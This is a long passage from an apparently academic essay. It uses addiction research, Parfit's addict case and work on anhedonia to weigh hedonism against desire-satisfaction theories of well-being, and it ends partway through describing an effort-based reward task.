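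In an earlier, more anatomical argument, Schroeder located pleasure in one part of the anterior cingulate cortex and held that this area lacks dopamine neurons' direct influence on movement. He concluded that pleasure has no more power to make people act than sight or hearing. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* replies that the evidence does not single out this area as the seat of pleasure, and that the area may influence action by other routes. The hedonic hotspots in the accumbens and the ventral pallidum also make it unlikely that pleasure depends on one patch of cortex.

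In *Human Motives*, Carruthers (2024) partly defends psychological hedonism. A familiar objection is that a father who saves for his daughter's education is thinking about her future, not his own enjoyment. In the version of hedonism that Carruthers constructs, the father need not expect any pleasure for himself. He imagines saving the money, imagines spending it, and chooses the option that gives him more pleasure as he imagines it. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* attributes an earlier view of this kind to the philosopher Moritz Schlick.

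Carruthers thinks this leads to psychological hedonism if pleasure is an intrinsically good feature of experience. But on his own account, the father's pleasure presents his daughter's education as worth having, and he pursues her education, not the pleasure. So Carruthers rejects psychological hedonism and accepts that people can have genuinely altruistic motives. Smithies also denies that his theory leads to psychological hedonism, since parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the pleasure.

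Even the version that Carruthers constructs has trouble with the extra game of solitaire. If a cue can create a goal directly, people sometimes pursue things without finding the prospect pleasant. A psychological hedonist could answer that the player, like the addict, is seeking relief from an uncomfortable urge. But if Carruthers is right about goals, the discomfort comes from having a goal and not reaching it, so a wish for relief can't have created the goal. Nobody knows how much human behaviour is like this, but psychological hedonism is a claim about everything people ultimately pursue, so a few clear cases would refute it.

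## Does satisfying an addict's craving do the addict any good?

An addict who seeks a drug without expecting to enjoy it is a problem for psychological hedonism and also for the desire-satisfaction theory, which seems to imply that she benefits every time she takes the drug. Whether the theory does imply this depends partly on what makes her take the drug, and researchers disagree about that.

### How "wanting" could grow without "liking"

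Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. It combines three claims:

1. When vulnerable people take an addictive drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, their dopamine systems come to react more strongly to the drug and its cues.
2. This change lasts for months or years after they stop.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" but not pleasure.

If all three are true, "wanting" for the drug should grow while the pleasure it gives stays the same or fades. The extra "wanting" focuses on the drug because the brain has learned to associate particular cues with it.

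Rats develop stronger sensitization and a stronger drive to get cocaine when they take it in short binges with pauses than when they can take it for six hours or more every day. The binge pattern is closer to how people use the drug. Very heavy use also causes tolerance, which can hide the sensitization for days or weeks after the animal stops. This may be one reason why craving is often stronger a month after quitting than in the first few days.

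A sensitized person doesn't crave the drug all the time. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until landing approaches. Robinson and Berridge think that surroundings where a drug is never available hold back the sensitized response.

Their theory is about people who feel intense urges despite terrible consequences, and often despite a sincere wish to stop. They do not claim that everyone who uses drugs becomes sensitized. By their figures, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4 per cent of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problems with them. Genes, hormones and past stress all affect a person's susceptibility.

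The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction does not require the pleasure of taking a drug to decline. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the belief that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. A hedonist can therefore say that many addicts still get some good out of their drug.

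Robinson and Berridge conclude that thirty years of evidence has strengthened their theory, but some of that evidence would also fit rival theories. For example, they cite an analysis of many studies in which a one-unit rise in measures of craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Someone who thinks addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal would also expect craving to come before relapse.

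### Compulsions in people with Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's patients provide a more direct test, because their medicines act on dopamine. Before treatment, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or have behavioural addictions. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of those who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges. These urges lead some patients to gamble, shop, binge eat or pursue sex compulsively.

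Other patients crave levodopa, take far more of it than their doctors prescribe, and sometimes visit several neurologists to get more. The craving can continue just after a dose, and may even get stronger, although researchers first assumed that these patients were suffering as each dose wore off. These patients do not necessarily like their medication any more than other patients do. Brain scans showed that those in whom levodopa released more dopamine reported wanting it more compulsively, but not liking it more.

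This is good evidence that raising dopamine activity can cause urges without a matching increase in pleasure. It is weaker evidence about ordinary addiction, since these patients have a brain disease and many people on the same medicines develop no compulsions. But these cases illustrate the question about well-being clearly. Suppose a retired man who never cared for betting changes his tablets and starts spending his nights at slot machines. If his urge to play counts as a desire, the simplest desire theory implies that the tablets have given him a new way to benefit.

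### Rats that sought out a painful rod

Gambling can at least be fun, but in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tested whether rats could come to "want" something that only hurt them. They used a virus to make neurons in the rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light. A metal rod stuck out of the cage wall and gave a rat a mildly painful shock if it touched the rod. The laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

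Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and stayed as far away as they could. Most of them also kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats flinched at every shock but kept going back. They took an average of five shocks on the first day and eight on the third, and about two-thirds of them nibbled or bit the rod. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it. Stimulated rats even worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

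Two results suggest that the rats were not just putting up with the shocks to get the laser. When they could switch on the laser by touching a metal spout, only 4 of 19 did so often, and those four were no more attracted to the rod than the rest. The rats also showed no special interest in a dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed the main result. Their stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for the controls. Stimulating only the neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the attraction. More of these rats worked for the laser alone, but those that never did still kept returning to the rod. None of the rats stayed close to the rod without touching it, which would have given them the laser without the shocks.

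The stimulation might also have dulled the pain. But the rats still flinched, and in a separate test the same stimulation made rats freeze longer when they heard a tone that predicted an unavoidable shock.

Robinson and Berridge take the experiment to show that "wanting" can occur without any "liking". The experiment is good evidence that an artificial brain state can produce this separation. It is less useful as a model of how addiction develops, because most of the attraction disappeared when the researchers turned off the laser, whereas sensitization can last for years.

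It is also unclear what the rats wanted. They sniffed the rod closely and sometimes seemed to hold back a paw to avoid a shock. Warlow and colleagues therefore suggest that "wanting what hurts" may differ from "wanting to be hurt". If a rat wanted only to be near the rod, a desire theorist could treat the shock as a separate harm. But she would still have to say that getting near the rod was good for the rat, which is hard to believe.

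### Other explanations of addiction

The usual view for much of the twentieth century was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. George Koob and his colleagues developed a version of this view in which each dose triggers a pleasant process and then an opposing, unpleasant one. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer.

On this account, the addict wants the drug only as a means to relief. Desire theorists usually ignore desires for mere means, but they count her desire for relief, and hedonists count the distress the drug removes. Both can say the relief is good for her, even if the dose makes her next withdrawal worse.

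Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal, and that withdrawal may also increase "wanting". But they doubt that withdrawal is the main cause of addiction, because people often relapse months after it has ended. They also cite a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal symptoms were modest and fairly short.

A second explanation is habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. He had lit up automatically because he always smoked after eating. If addicts take drugs this way, they need not desire them at all, and like Quinn's man who turns on radios, they satisfy no desire by taking them.

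Habit does not easily explain the ingenuity of addicts who have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price in new circumstances every day. Some habit theorists add that addicts feel they must perform the habitual action, which they compare to the urges in Tourette's syndrome, and suggest that not performing it causes distress. If so, the addict does have a desire, but it is again for relief.

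Other researchers emphasise weakened self-control. Poor functioning in the prefrontal cortex, which may come before drug use or result from it, makes urges harder to resist. On this explanation, the addict may really desire the drug, much as someone on a diet desires cake. Robinson and Berridge agree that weak control contributes to addiction, but point out that there must also be a strong urge that needs controlling.

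The last of these explanations is almost the opposite of sensitization. On this view, addicts have too little dopamine activity, so they get less pleasure from everything and take drugs to make up for it. If so, the addict really desires the pleasure the drug gives her, and a dose that provides it does her some good according to both hedonism and desire theories.

Supporters of the low-dopamine view cite brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may have caused the loss, that some studies do not find it, and that the same people often respond strongly to drug cues. The setting also seems to matter, since cocaine users showed a sensitized dopamine response when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. The low-dopamine view also tends to assume that dopamine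 produces pleasure, which the rat experiments make doubtful. A shortage of dopamine might better explain why addicts lose interest in other things than why they would enjoy them less.

Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory in these replies, and more than one explanation could be true of the same person. Some theorists also deny that addiction is compulsive, because addicts can often resist and do respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge answer that a starving person, too, can refuse food once or several times, but the urge affects her choices until she gives in. If they are right, an addict's choice to take the drug does not settle whether it is good for her.

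### Parfit's addict

Real addicts have so many possible motives that they are a poor test of a theory of well-being. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes a simpler, imaginary case. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You always have plenty of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

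You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and you would regret it afterwards. But these feelings might not be very strong, since the only practical drawback is having to carry the drug with you. Your desire for the injection each morning could be much stronger.

Parfit uses the case against what he calls summative theories, which add up the satisfaction and frustration of all a person's desires. His objection runs as follows:

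1. According to a summative desire theory, a life goes better if it contains a greater total of satisfied desire, minus frustrated desire.
2. Becoming an addict would give you a strong desire every day that you always satisfy, and this would outweigh your frustrated wish not to be an addict.
3. So the theory implies that becoming an addict would make your life better.
4. It would not make your life better.
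5. So the theory is false.

A desire theorist might reply that you want the injection only to prevent the pain that would otherwise begin an hour later. The desire would then be for a means, and she could ignore it. This is a good reply if real addicts are mainly avoiding withdrawal. But Parfit can stipulate that you want the injection for its own sake. The incentive-sensitization theory makes such a desire easier to imagine, because a burst of "wanting" does not depend on believing that the drug will prevent anything.

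Parfit's case also differs from most real addiction in that real addicts often enjoy their drug, at least at first. They also go for hours without it, spend money they need for other things, and let down people they love. Parfit removes both the pleasure and the harm to test whether satisfying a strong desire is good in itself. The drug users who pressed a button for doses of cocaine they could not feel were close to Parfit's addict in one respect, but the experiment did not show that they had a strong desire.

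### Counting the whole balance

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends a summative theory. On the simplest version, a person's well-being is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus that of her frustrated ones. Heathwood does not discuss Parfit's addict in the paper, but he describes a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Satisfying his desire to drink is bad for the man overall because it frustrates many of his other desires.

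The same reasoning works for most real addicts. Invented strengths for one day's desires show how their situation differs from the one Parfit describes.

| Desire | Real addict | Parfit's addict |
|---|---|---|
| To take the drug (satisfied) | +10 | +10 |
| To be free of the drug (frustrated) | −5 | −2 |
| To keep a job (frustrated) | −6 | – |
| To see her children (frustrated) | −7 | – |
| Total | −8 | +8 |

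The theory correctly implies that the real addict is worse off, but it also implies that Parfit's addict is better off, so this reply does not answer his objection.

Heathwood could question the second total. On his version of the theory, a desire is satisfied only while the person still has it and is getting what she wants, and the longer this lasts, the more it counts. A one-minute injection that the addict wants with strength 10 adds 10 units, but if her wish to be free of the drug has strength 2 and is frustrated for ten minutes, that subtracts 20. Parfit could respond by replacing the injection with a pump that runs all day and supposing that the addict wants it running the whole time. The total would then be positive again.

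Alternatively, Heathwood could accept that Parfit's addict benefits. He says the same of a man who sees late-night advertisements and develops a craving for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. If the man is still glad to have it when it arrives, Heathwood thinks it has done him some good, however the desire came about. That is plausible because the man is glad, but Parfit's addict has nothing to be glad about and regrets being an addict.

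Suppose, in a variation on Parfit's case, that the addict will die painlessly forty minutes after waking, before going without the injection could cause her any pain. She badly wants the injection, but it is hard to see what she would lose by missing it. It might be kind to give a real addict the drug in her last hour, but only because we would expect it to bring her relief or pleasure.

### Ignoring desires that people would rather not have

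Parfit considers excluding any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the addict's craving, but Parfit thinks it would also exclude the desire to be out of severe pain. Someone in agony would prefer not to have that desire, because on his view the sensation would not be painful if she did not dislike it. The theory would then imply, absurdly, that agony cannot be bad for her.

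As Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, this argument relies on a desire theory of pain. A felt-quality theorist could say that the pain would remain even if the person stopped minding it. But Parfit's objection doesn't need his theory of pain. Some drugs stop people disliking their sensations without changing the sensations themselves. Most people in agony would gladly take one, so they would prefer to lose their desire to be out of that state. It would be a mistake to ignore the desire because of that preference.

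### Counting only desires about one's life as a whole

Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even after becoming addicted, so a global theory implies that the injections do not benefit you. Your desire each morning doesn't count because you have already taken it into account when deciding which life you prefer.

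A global theory gives the right answer about Parfit's addict, but Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out that it has trouble with self-sacrifice. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and after some thought you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill you instead. You have chosen a life that ends now over one that continues, so a global theory seems to imply that dying was best for you. A summative theory avoids this result because it also counts the desires you would have satisfied had you lived.

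A defender of the global theory could say that your preference was about the workers, not about your own life. But you might also want to be someone who does not sacrifice five other people to save himself, and that is a desire about your life.

Another problem is that global desires can change. In his guide to Parfit, Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them. Suppose Parfit's drug worked like that pill, so that within a month you sincerely preferred a life of injections. Parfit thinks we should judge a possible life partly by the preferences the person would have in it. Your earlier and later preferences would conflict, and if the later one was much stronger, his theory would imply that becoming an addict was good for you. He avoids this conclusion only by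 supposing that you would keep regretting your addiction.

Global theories also leave out too much. A drinker who wants to be sober may still enjoy tonight's whisky. The whisky may be bad for her overall, but it is hard to believe that her enjoyment does her no good. A newborn has no preferences about its life as a whole, so it is unclear how a purely global theory could explain why being fed and comforted is good for it.

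### Counting only informed desires

Some desire theorists count only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. This view explains why a drug does no good to someone who takes it only because a friend told her it was harmless. But Parfit's addict already knows everything relevant about her injections. The incentive-sensitization theory suggests that information might not rid many real addicts of their cravings either, since people can "want" a drug after they have stopped expecting to enjoy it.

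An informed addict might still advise herself not to take the drug. But a theorist who counts only that advice is relying on her preference about how her life should go, and is back to something very close to the global theory.

The man at the polluted river is a different kind of counterexample. He would not want to drink if he were fully informed, but he seems better off in the few minutes after drinking than he would have been if he had stayed thirsty. Heathwood's summative theory can explain this, but a theory that counts only informed desires has difficulty doing so.

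Full information also does not guarantee sensible desires. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who prefers counting blades of grass to doing useful mathematics, although he knows he could succeed at the mathematics. Parfit adds someone who, even when informed, prefers to cause other people as much pain as possible without being caught. Heathwood accepts that both kinds of people can be well off, but says their lives lack excellence or virtue. That answer is reasonable for the man who counts grass, because he presumably finds the counting appealing. The same answer is harder to give for someone who gets nothing from her injection except the end of a craving.

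Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would want with full information, but he eventually added that her desires must be in harmony with reason. A theorist who excludes the addict's craving on this ground is explaining the addict's good partly by what is worth wanting, and not only by what she wants. Heathwood later proposed that only desires involving genuine attraction count. This avoids relying on facts about what is worth wanting, and it would exclude the craving as long as nothing about the injection appeals to the addict.

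## Which kind of desire should count towards well-being?

A man who has worked in his room all morning longs for fresh air and the smell of flowers. As he gets up to go for a walk, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He still longs to be outside, but he spends the afternoon with the acquaintance. If anyone asks, he will say he didn't want to visit at all. But nobody forced him, so in some sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

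Heathwood takes this example from the philosopher Justin Gosling and concludes that "want" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to bring about, so anyone who does something voluntarily wanted to do it. In the other sense, people want something when they are genuinely attracted to it, which means they find it appealing, feel at least some enthusiasm for it and tend to view it with pleasure. The man wanted to see his acquaintance only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being, so satisfying a merely behavioural desire does a person no good in itself.

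The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, which can be very different from the strength of an attraction, which is how much the thing appeals to them. In an example from Fred Feldman, Lois is at a museum when she hears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. Lois agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else she wants that day, so her behavioural desire is very strong. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and feels nothing about it. It would be absurd to say that overhearing the remark greatly benefited her by giving her a strong desire that was certain to be satisfied.

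### The last slice of pizza and the smoker's month

Two friends badly want the last slice of pizza, but neither says so. One says she is full and lets her friend have it. She craves the slice all evening, but she would make the same choice again because she thinks it was right and selfless.

She seems to have given up a slice of pizza for her friend's sake. But if behavioural desires count, she did what was best for herself, since she got the outcome she most wanted and never changed her mind. A desire theorist cannot reply that she lost years of satisfied desires, as they could about dying in the trolley case. Heathwood's restriction solves the problem, because eating the slice appealed to her and her friend's eating it did not.

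Heathwood admits that real cases are more mixed. She might enjoy seeing her friend eat the slice, or feel guilty if she took it herself. If those feelings were strong enough, giving it away would be best for her, and he thinks this is the right result. For the same reason, he doesn't exclude all desires about other people, as some desire theorists do. If a fan's greatest wish is for her team to win, she benefits when it does, even though the wish isn't about her own life.

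In Heathwood's other case, a smoker decides to quit and spends a month craving cigarettes almost constantly. At every moment he chooses not to smoke, so in the behavioural sense that is what he most wants, and he always gets it. A theory that counts behavioural desires therefore implies that he had a good month, but he would say that it was very hard and that he never wants to repeat it.

The benefits of quitting normally come later, so Heathwood also imagines that the man dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of the month. In that case quitting did him no good, and he would have been better off smoking. The attraction theory can explain this, because cigarettes strongly appealed to him and going without them didn't.

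These cases are good evidence that behavioural desire is the wrong kind of desire for a theory of well-being. They don't favour a desire theory over hedonism, because a hedonist can say that the woman missed a pleasure and the smoker had an unpleasant month.

### Is attraction a kind of "wanting"?

Genuine attraction does not match any of the states that neuroscientists usually distinguish. It is not simply "wanting", because "wanting" can draw an animal to something that hurts it, as it drew the rats to the electrified rod. It is not "liking", because "liking" is a reaction to a reward already present, and the woman is attracted to a slice she never eats. It also differs from cognitive desire, because the smoker expects life without cigarettes to be good for him and sincerely wants it, but during the month it doesn't really appeal to him.

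A burst of "wanting" might still feel like attraction. When the man in the office kitchen sees the bag, it catches his attention, and the crisps may look delicious. He might say that they appealed to him and be surprised a minute later by how little he enjoyed them. But Heathwood says that some addicts feel compelled to take their drug and aren't enthusiastic about the prospect. Carruthers's extra game of solitaire, which he plays while bored and expecting no enjoyment, seems similar. Cravings probably vary in whether they feel like attraction.

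Heathwood also describes a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the ritual of injecting appealing in itself, including tying the tourniquet and inserting the needle. He says that people tend to become attracted to things closely associated with what already attracts them. Much the same happened to the rats that nibbled and bit a metal lever because it came before food. Berridge and Robinson would explain the rats' behaviour by "wanting", and could explain the addict's fondness for the needle in the same way. If they are right, at least some genuine attraction may come from "wanting".

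The example of the smoker makes this hard for Heathwood to deny. He says that the smoker wants cigarettes "with gusto" and has a bad month because these desires go unsatisfied. Smokers who took dopamine-blocking drugs craved cigarettes less but liked them just as much, which suggests that such cravings consist partly of "wanting". If the smoker's cravings count towards his well-being, Heathwood needs to explain why the cravings of an addict who no longer enjoys her drug do not.

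Researchers could study this by lowering dopamine in people who are craving something and asking them to rate separately how strong the urge is and how appealing the prospect is. If the urge weakened but the appeal stayed the same, Heathwood could say more confidently that craving and attraction are different states. If both ratings fell, it would be harder to separate the two states.

### A dilemma for the attraction theory

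Heathwood discusses two versions of Parfit's addict, who wakes every morning with a strong desire for a harmless injection. If the injection holds no appeal for her, she is like Quinn's man who turns on radios, and getting it does her no good. If it appeals to her, and she stays attracted to how it makes her feel, Heathwood thinks it benefits her. He compares this to introducing someone to a new food or hobby that they come to love. But people enjoy the foods and hobbies they love, and Parfit stipulated that the injection and its effects are not pleasant.

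Whether she benefits therefore depends on what attraction is. If it is only a felt motivation, it can be strong even when the person neither enjoys the thing nor expects to. An addict could then be strongly attracted to injections that give her no pleasure, and the theory would again face Parfit's counterexample, because it would imply that every injection was good for her.

If attraction instead requires pleasure, at least in the thought of the desired thing, the theory can exclude cravings that involve no pleasure. But whether a desire counts then depends on pleasure, so the theory has moved closer to hedonism.

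Heathwood has a possible reply, though he does not rely on it. He believes that being attracted to something one believes one has amounts to taking pleasure in it, and that attraction is more basic than pleasure. If so, an addict who gets no pleasure from her injection is not attracted to it while she is having it. Perhaps it attracted her beforehand, but on Heathwood's version of the desire theory a desire is satisfied only while the person still has that desire, so she gains nothing from the injection.

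This reply deals with the addict without defining attraction as a kind of pleasure. It also brings the theory very close to hedonism in practice, because people who benefit from getting what they want, and know they have got it, always take pleasure in it. The two theories would differ mainly about people who are wrong about whether they have what they want, or who don't know, like the mother whose son's ship has docked.

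### Being able to say what is appealing

Another way to exclude empty cravings is to ask what the person sees in the thing they want. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that satisfying an odd desire, such as the wish to count blades of grass or collect a giant heap of lint, can benefit a person who could, if asked, describe the thing in a way that helps others understand what is good about it. Bruckner is defending the desire theory against critics who find it obvious that satisfying such desires could not benefit anyone.

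Bruckner applies the same test to ordinary desires. If a woman who wants to watch the sunset can say that the colours are gorgeous, or that it is a pleasant way to end a hectic day, then watching it is good for her. If she can say only that she was brought up to do it and it is now a habit, Bruckner doubts that it does her any good. An addict who can say only that she has to have her injection would also fail the test, so Bruckner would not need to decide whether her craving involves pleasure.

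But the test gives too much importance to being able to explain oneself. A baby who wants to be rocked cannot describe what is good about it, and neither can a dog who wants a walk. Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, proposes that a desire counts if something about its object attracts the person, and that it counts because of this attraction. On this view, the grass counter can still benefit from his counting, and the baby from being rocked. Lin's amendment is an improvement, but a desire theorist who accepts it still has to say whether a craving is a kind of attraction.

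### Hedonic subjectivism

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, accepts that pleasure determines which attitudes matter. On his view, a person's attitude makes something good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. Someone who happily daydreams about having a flying car takes pleasure in having one, even though no such car exists.

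On hedonic subjectivism, the thing a person takes pleasure in is good for them, as well as the pleasure, so the view is not a form of hedonism. In one of Pallies's examples, an inexperienced violinist plays at a party and delights in the idea of being the centre of attention. She is so absorbed in the music that she never learns whether anybody listened. According to Pallies, her life went better if they did, even if she felt the same either way. A hedonist who counts only how much pleasure people feel has to deny this. Feldman describes a form of hedonism on which pleasure in something real is worth more, which implies that her life went better if people listened. But on that view only her pleasure was good for her in itself, whereas Pallies holds that the audience's attention was too. Hedonic subjectivism also implies that life in the experience machine lacks many goods, since most of what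 its users take pleasure in does not exist.

Pallies uses a variant of Parfit's case to argue that "wanting" alone does not make anything good for a person. An addict wears a device on her wrist that releases her drug when she presses a button. She gets regular urges to press it, which go away as soon as she does. She takes no pleasure in the drug or in the thought of it. She hardly seems better off than someone with no urges and no drug.

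In the example, the addict takes no pleasure in thinking about the drug, but many real addicts probably do, even when the drug itself has become disappointing. Hedonic subjectivism then seems to imply that getting the drug is good for them, because it counts a pleasant daydream about something as taking pleasure in that thing. Pallies could avoid this by counting only things the person would take pleasure in if she knew she had them. This would exclude the disappointing drug but not the violinist's audience, since the violinist would be delighted to learn that people had listened.

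The philosopher David Chalmers raises a different difficulty by imagining "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They may still want to advance science and help others, so it seems some things would be good for them. Pallies replies that having goals and pursuing them skilfully is not enough for this, because a being with no consciousness could do the same. He challenges Chalmers to say what feeling, other than pleasure or displeasure, would make a Vulcan care about her goals.

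Heathwood says something similar about a being that tries to win at chess but doesn't find winning appealing or mind losing. He thinks winning, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, does it no good. This is convincing about a game of chess, but less so about a Vulcan who works on a vaccine for forty years and finally succeeds. Pallies can allow that her success is good for her whatever her attitude to it, since he leaves room for objective goods such as achievement. But that answer won't satisfy someone who thinks her success is good for her because she wanted it.

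### Attraction and aversion

In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies (2022) rejects the usual assumption that a stronger desire brings both a greater benefit when satisfied and a greater loss when not. He would hate to be covered in ants, but he takes it for granted that he won't be and feels no joy about it. He would love to be on television, but it doesn't upset him that he probably never will be. He illustrates the effects on his well-being with the following numbers, where zero is the well-being of someone who doesn't care either way.

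| Desire | If satisfied | If not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

Neither of these two desires has the larger number in both columns, as the stronger one would if benefits and harms both grew with the strength of a desire. Pallies therefore replaces desire with two attitudes, attraction and aversion. On this view, getting what attracts us is good, but missing it is not bad in itself. Getting what we are averse to is bad, but avoiding it is not good in itself, because otherwise people could improve their lives by dreading disasters that never happen.

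Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, tentatively reaches a similar view with a different argument. He imagines a simple animal that dislikes a taste while tasting it but cannot conceive of the taste being absent. The animal has an aversion to the taste but no desire for it to stop, so aversion is not just a desire for something not to happen. This argument works only if desire and aversion are ways of finding things appealing or unappealing. If they are instead behavioural dispositions, an animal disposed to stop a taste is thereby disposed to bring about its absence, so aversion to the taste is the same as desire for its absence.

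Heathwood takes seriously the idea that not getting what one wants is also bad in itself. Suppose a passenger on a train from Edinburgh to St Andrews hears a rumour of free beer. He would love one, but when the rumour turns out to be false, he isn't at all disappointed. At first he seems slightly worse off than a passenger who never wanted a beer.

Heathwood compares this with his dislike of feeling his shirt tag on his neck. When he can't feel the tag, he is no better off than someone who wouldn't mind it. If avoiding what one dislikes is not good in itself, missing a beer one would have liked may not be bad in itself. Heathwood does not consider this argument conclusive.

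Heathwood's later view changes how he can explain the smoker's bad month. In 2019 he attributed it to the man's unsatisfied attraction to cigarettes. If missing what attracts us is not bad in itself, the month was bad only because the man was averse to going without cigarettes, or because his cravings were unpleasant. This is plausible, since Heathwood thinks people who want something for its own sake nearly always mind not having it. But attraction then explains only what the man missed, not why the month was bad.

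Shelly Kagan worries that separating the attitudes would allow the same thing to be both intrinsically good and intrinsically bad for someone. Pallies does not find this troubling. He might both look forward to and dread a long car ride with an old school friend, and he thinks the ride could then be both good and bad for him. A drug might likewise be both good and bad for an addict who finds it both appealing and repellent.

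Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, objects that attraction and aversion can each raise or lower well-being, because each can produce good and bad feelings. People feel joy when they think they are getting what attracts them and disappointment when they think they are not. They feel dread when they expect something they are averse to and relief when they escape it. He argues that a day of constant disappointment would be worse than a day spent staring at a wall and feeling nothing, and that a day of constant relief would be better.

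Pallies and Heathwood can agree that disappointment is bad, but a pure desire theory has to explain why. On such a theory, disappointment is bad for a person only if she is averse to it. Fanciullo argues that this leads to a regress. Knowing that she has a feeling she is averse to would make her anxious. Her anxiety would be bad only if she were averse to that too, which would make her more anxious. But someone who is disappointed about missing a pizza does not usually feel anxious about her disappointment.

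The weak point in this argument is the claim that an aversion to a present feeling must produce a further feeling. Heathwood could say that her aversion to the disappointment makes it unpleasant, so no extra anxiety is needed. Fanciullo suggests instead that feeling disappointed may be a way of seeing one's desire as unsatisfied. The disappointment could then be bad for her without a separate aversion to it.

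Pallies's later view avoids the regress more simply, because he accepts that pleasure and displeasure are good and bad in themselves. So he can say that the relief an addict feels when she takes her drug after a miserable morning is good for her, even if taking the drug is not.

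## What do the different forms of anhedonia show about well-being?

An addict who takes a drug she no longer enjoys has "wanting" without much "liking". Some people with depression seem to have the opposite problem. In 1987 the psychiatrist Donald Klein noted that many depressed patients appeared to enjoy good things within easy reach, yet complained bitterly that they felt no desire to obtain them. Psychiatrists call this anhedonia, but they also use the word when patients no longer enjoy anything.

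### One word for two losses

In 1896, Théodule Ribot described anhedonia as an inability to experience pleasure. *The neurobiology of motivational anhedonia in patients with depression* notes that the definition in the current American diagnostic manual also includes loss of interest. By that definition, a man who still cooks every night but no longer enjoys his food can have the same symptom as a man who loves his dinner but can't bring himself to cook it.

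Treadway and Zald (2011), in *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression*, suggest that psychiatrists merged reduced enjoyment with reduced motivation because they had long assumed that people pursue what they find pleasant, and vice versa. Treadway and Zald proposed calling reduced enjoyment of a reward "consummatory anhedonia" and reduced motivation to pursue it "motivational anhedonia", terms meant to correspond roughly to "liking" and "wanting".

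The distinction also helped with a puzzle about dopamine. There was some evidence that dopamine works abnormally in at least some depressed people, but rats without dopamine still react normally to sugar. If low dopamine contributes to depression, it may mainly affect how much people pursue rewards.

Loss of drive seems to be an important part of depression. In a project Treadway and Zald describe, researchers interviewed 1,523 people and found that diminished drive raised the odds of a depression diagnosis about fiftyfold. Loss of interest or pleasure, as measured by the standard question, raised them about thirtyfold, even though it counted towards the diagnosis and diminished drive did not. Yet the items on the usual anhedonia questionnaires were almost entirely about pleasure, and Treadway and Zald knew of no laboratory study that had directly measured motivation in depressed patients.

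Later writers have not always kept the terms apart. *Happy or not?*, a 2025 study of anhedonia in everyday life, describes the motivational form as an inability to get pleasure from anticipation. But someone can plan a holiday without any excitement, or daydream happily about one and never book it. The difference matters to hedonists. On their view, losing the pleasure of looking forward to something is bad in itself, while reduced pursuit is bad only because it leads to less pleasure. Depressed people may lose both this pleasure and the motivation to pursue things. In an experiment that Treadway and Zald review, depressed people reported less positive emotion than healthy people while they waited for money.

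### Choosing between an easy task and a hard one

To measure pursuit more directly, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, adapted a test in which rats choose between a small, easy reward and a larger one that takes more work. In the human version, the easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger of the preferred hand, for a possible $1.00. The hard task is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for a possible $1.24 to $4.30.

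Before choosing, people see the prize for the hard task and the chance of being paid for completing either task, which is 12, 50 or 88 per cent. On average, completing a task earns its prize multiplied by that chance.

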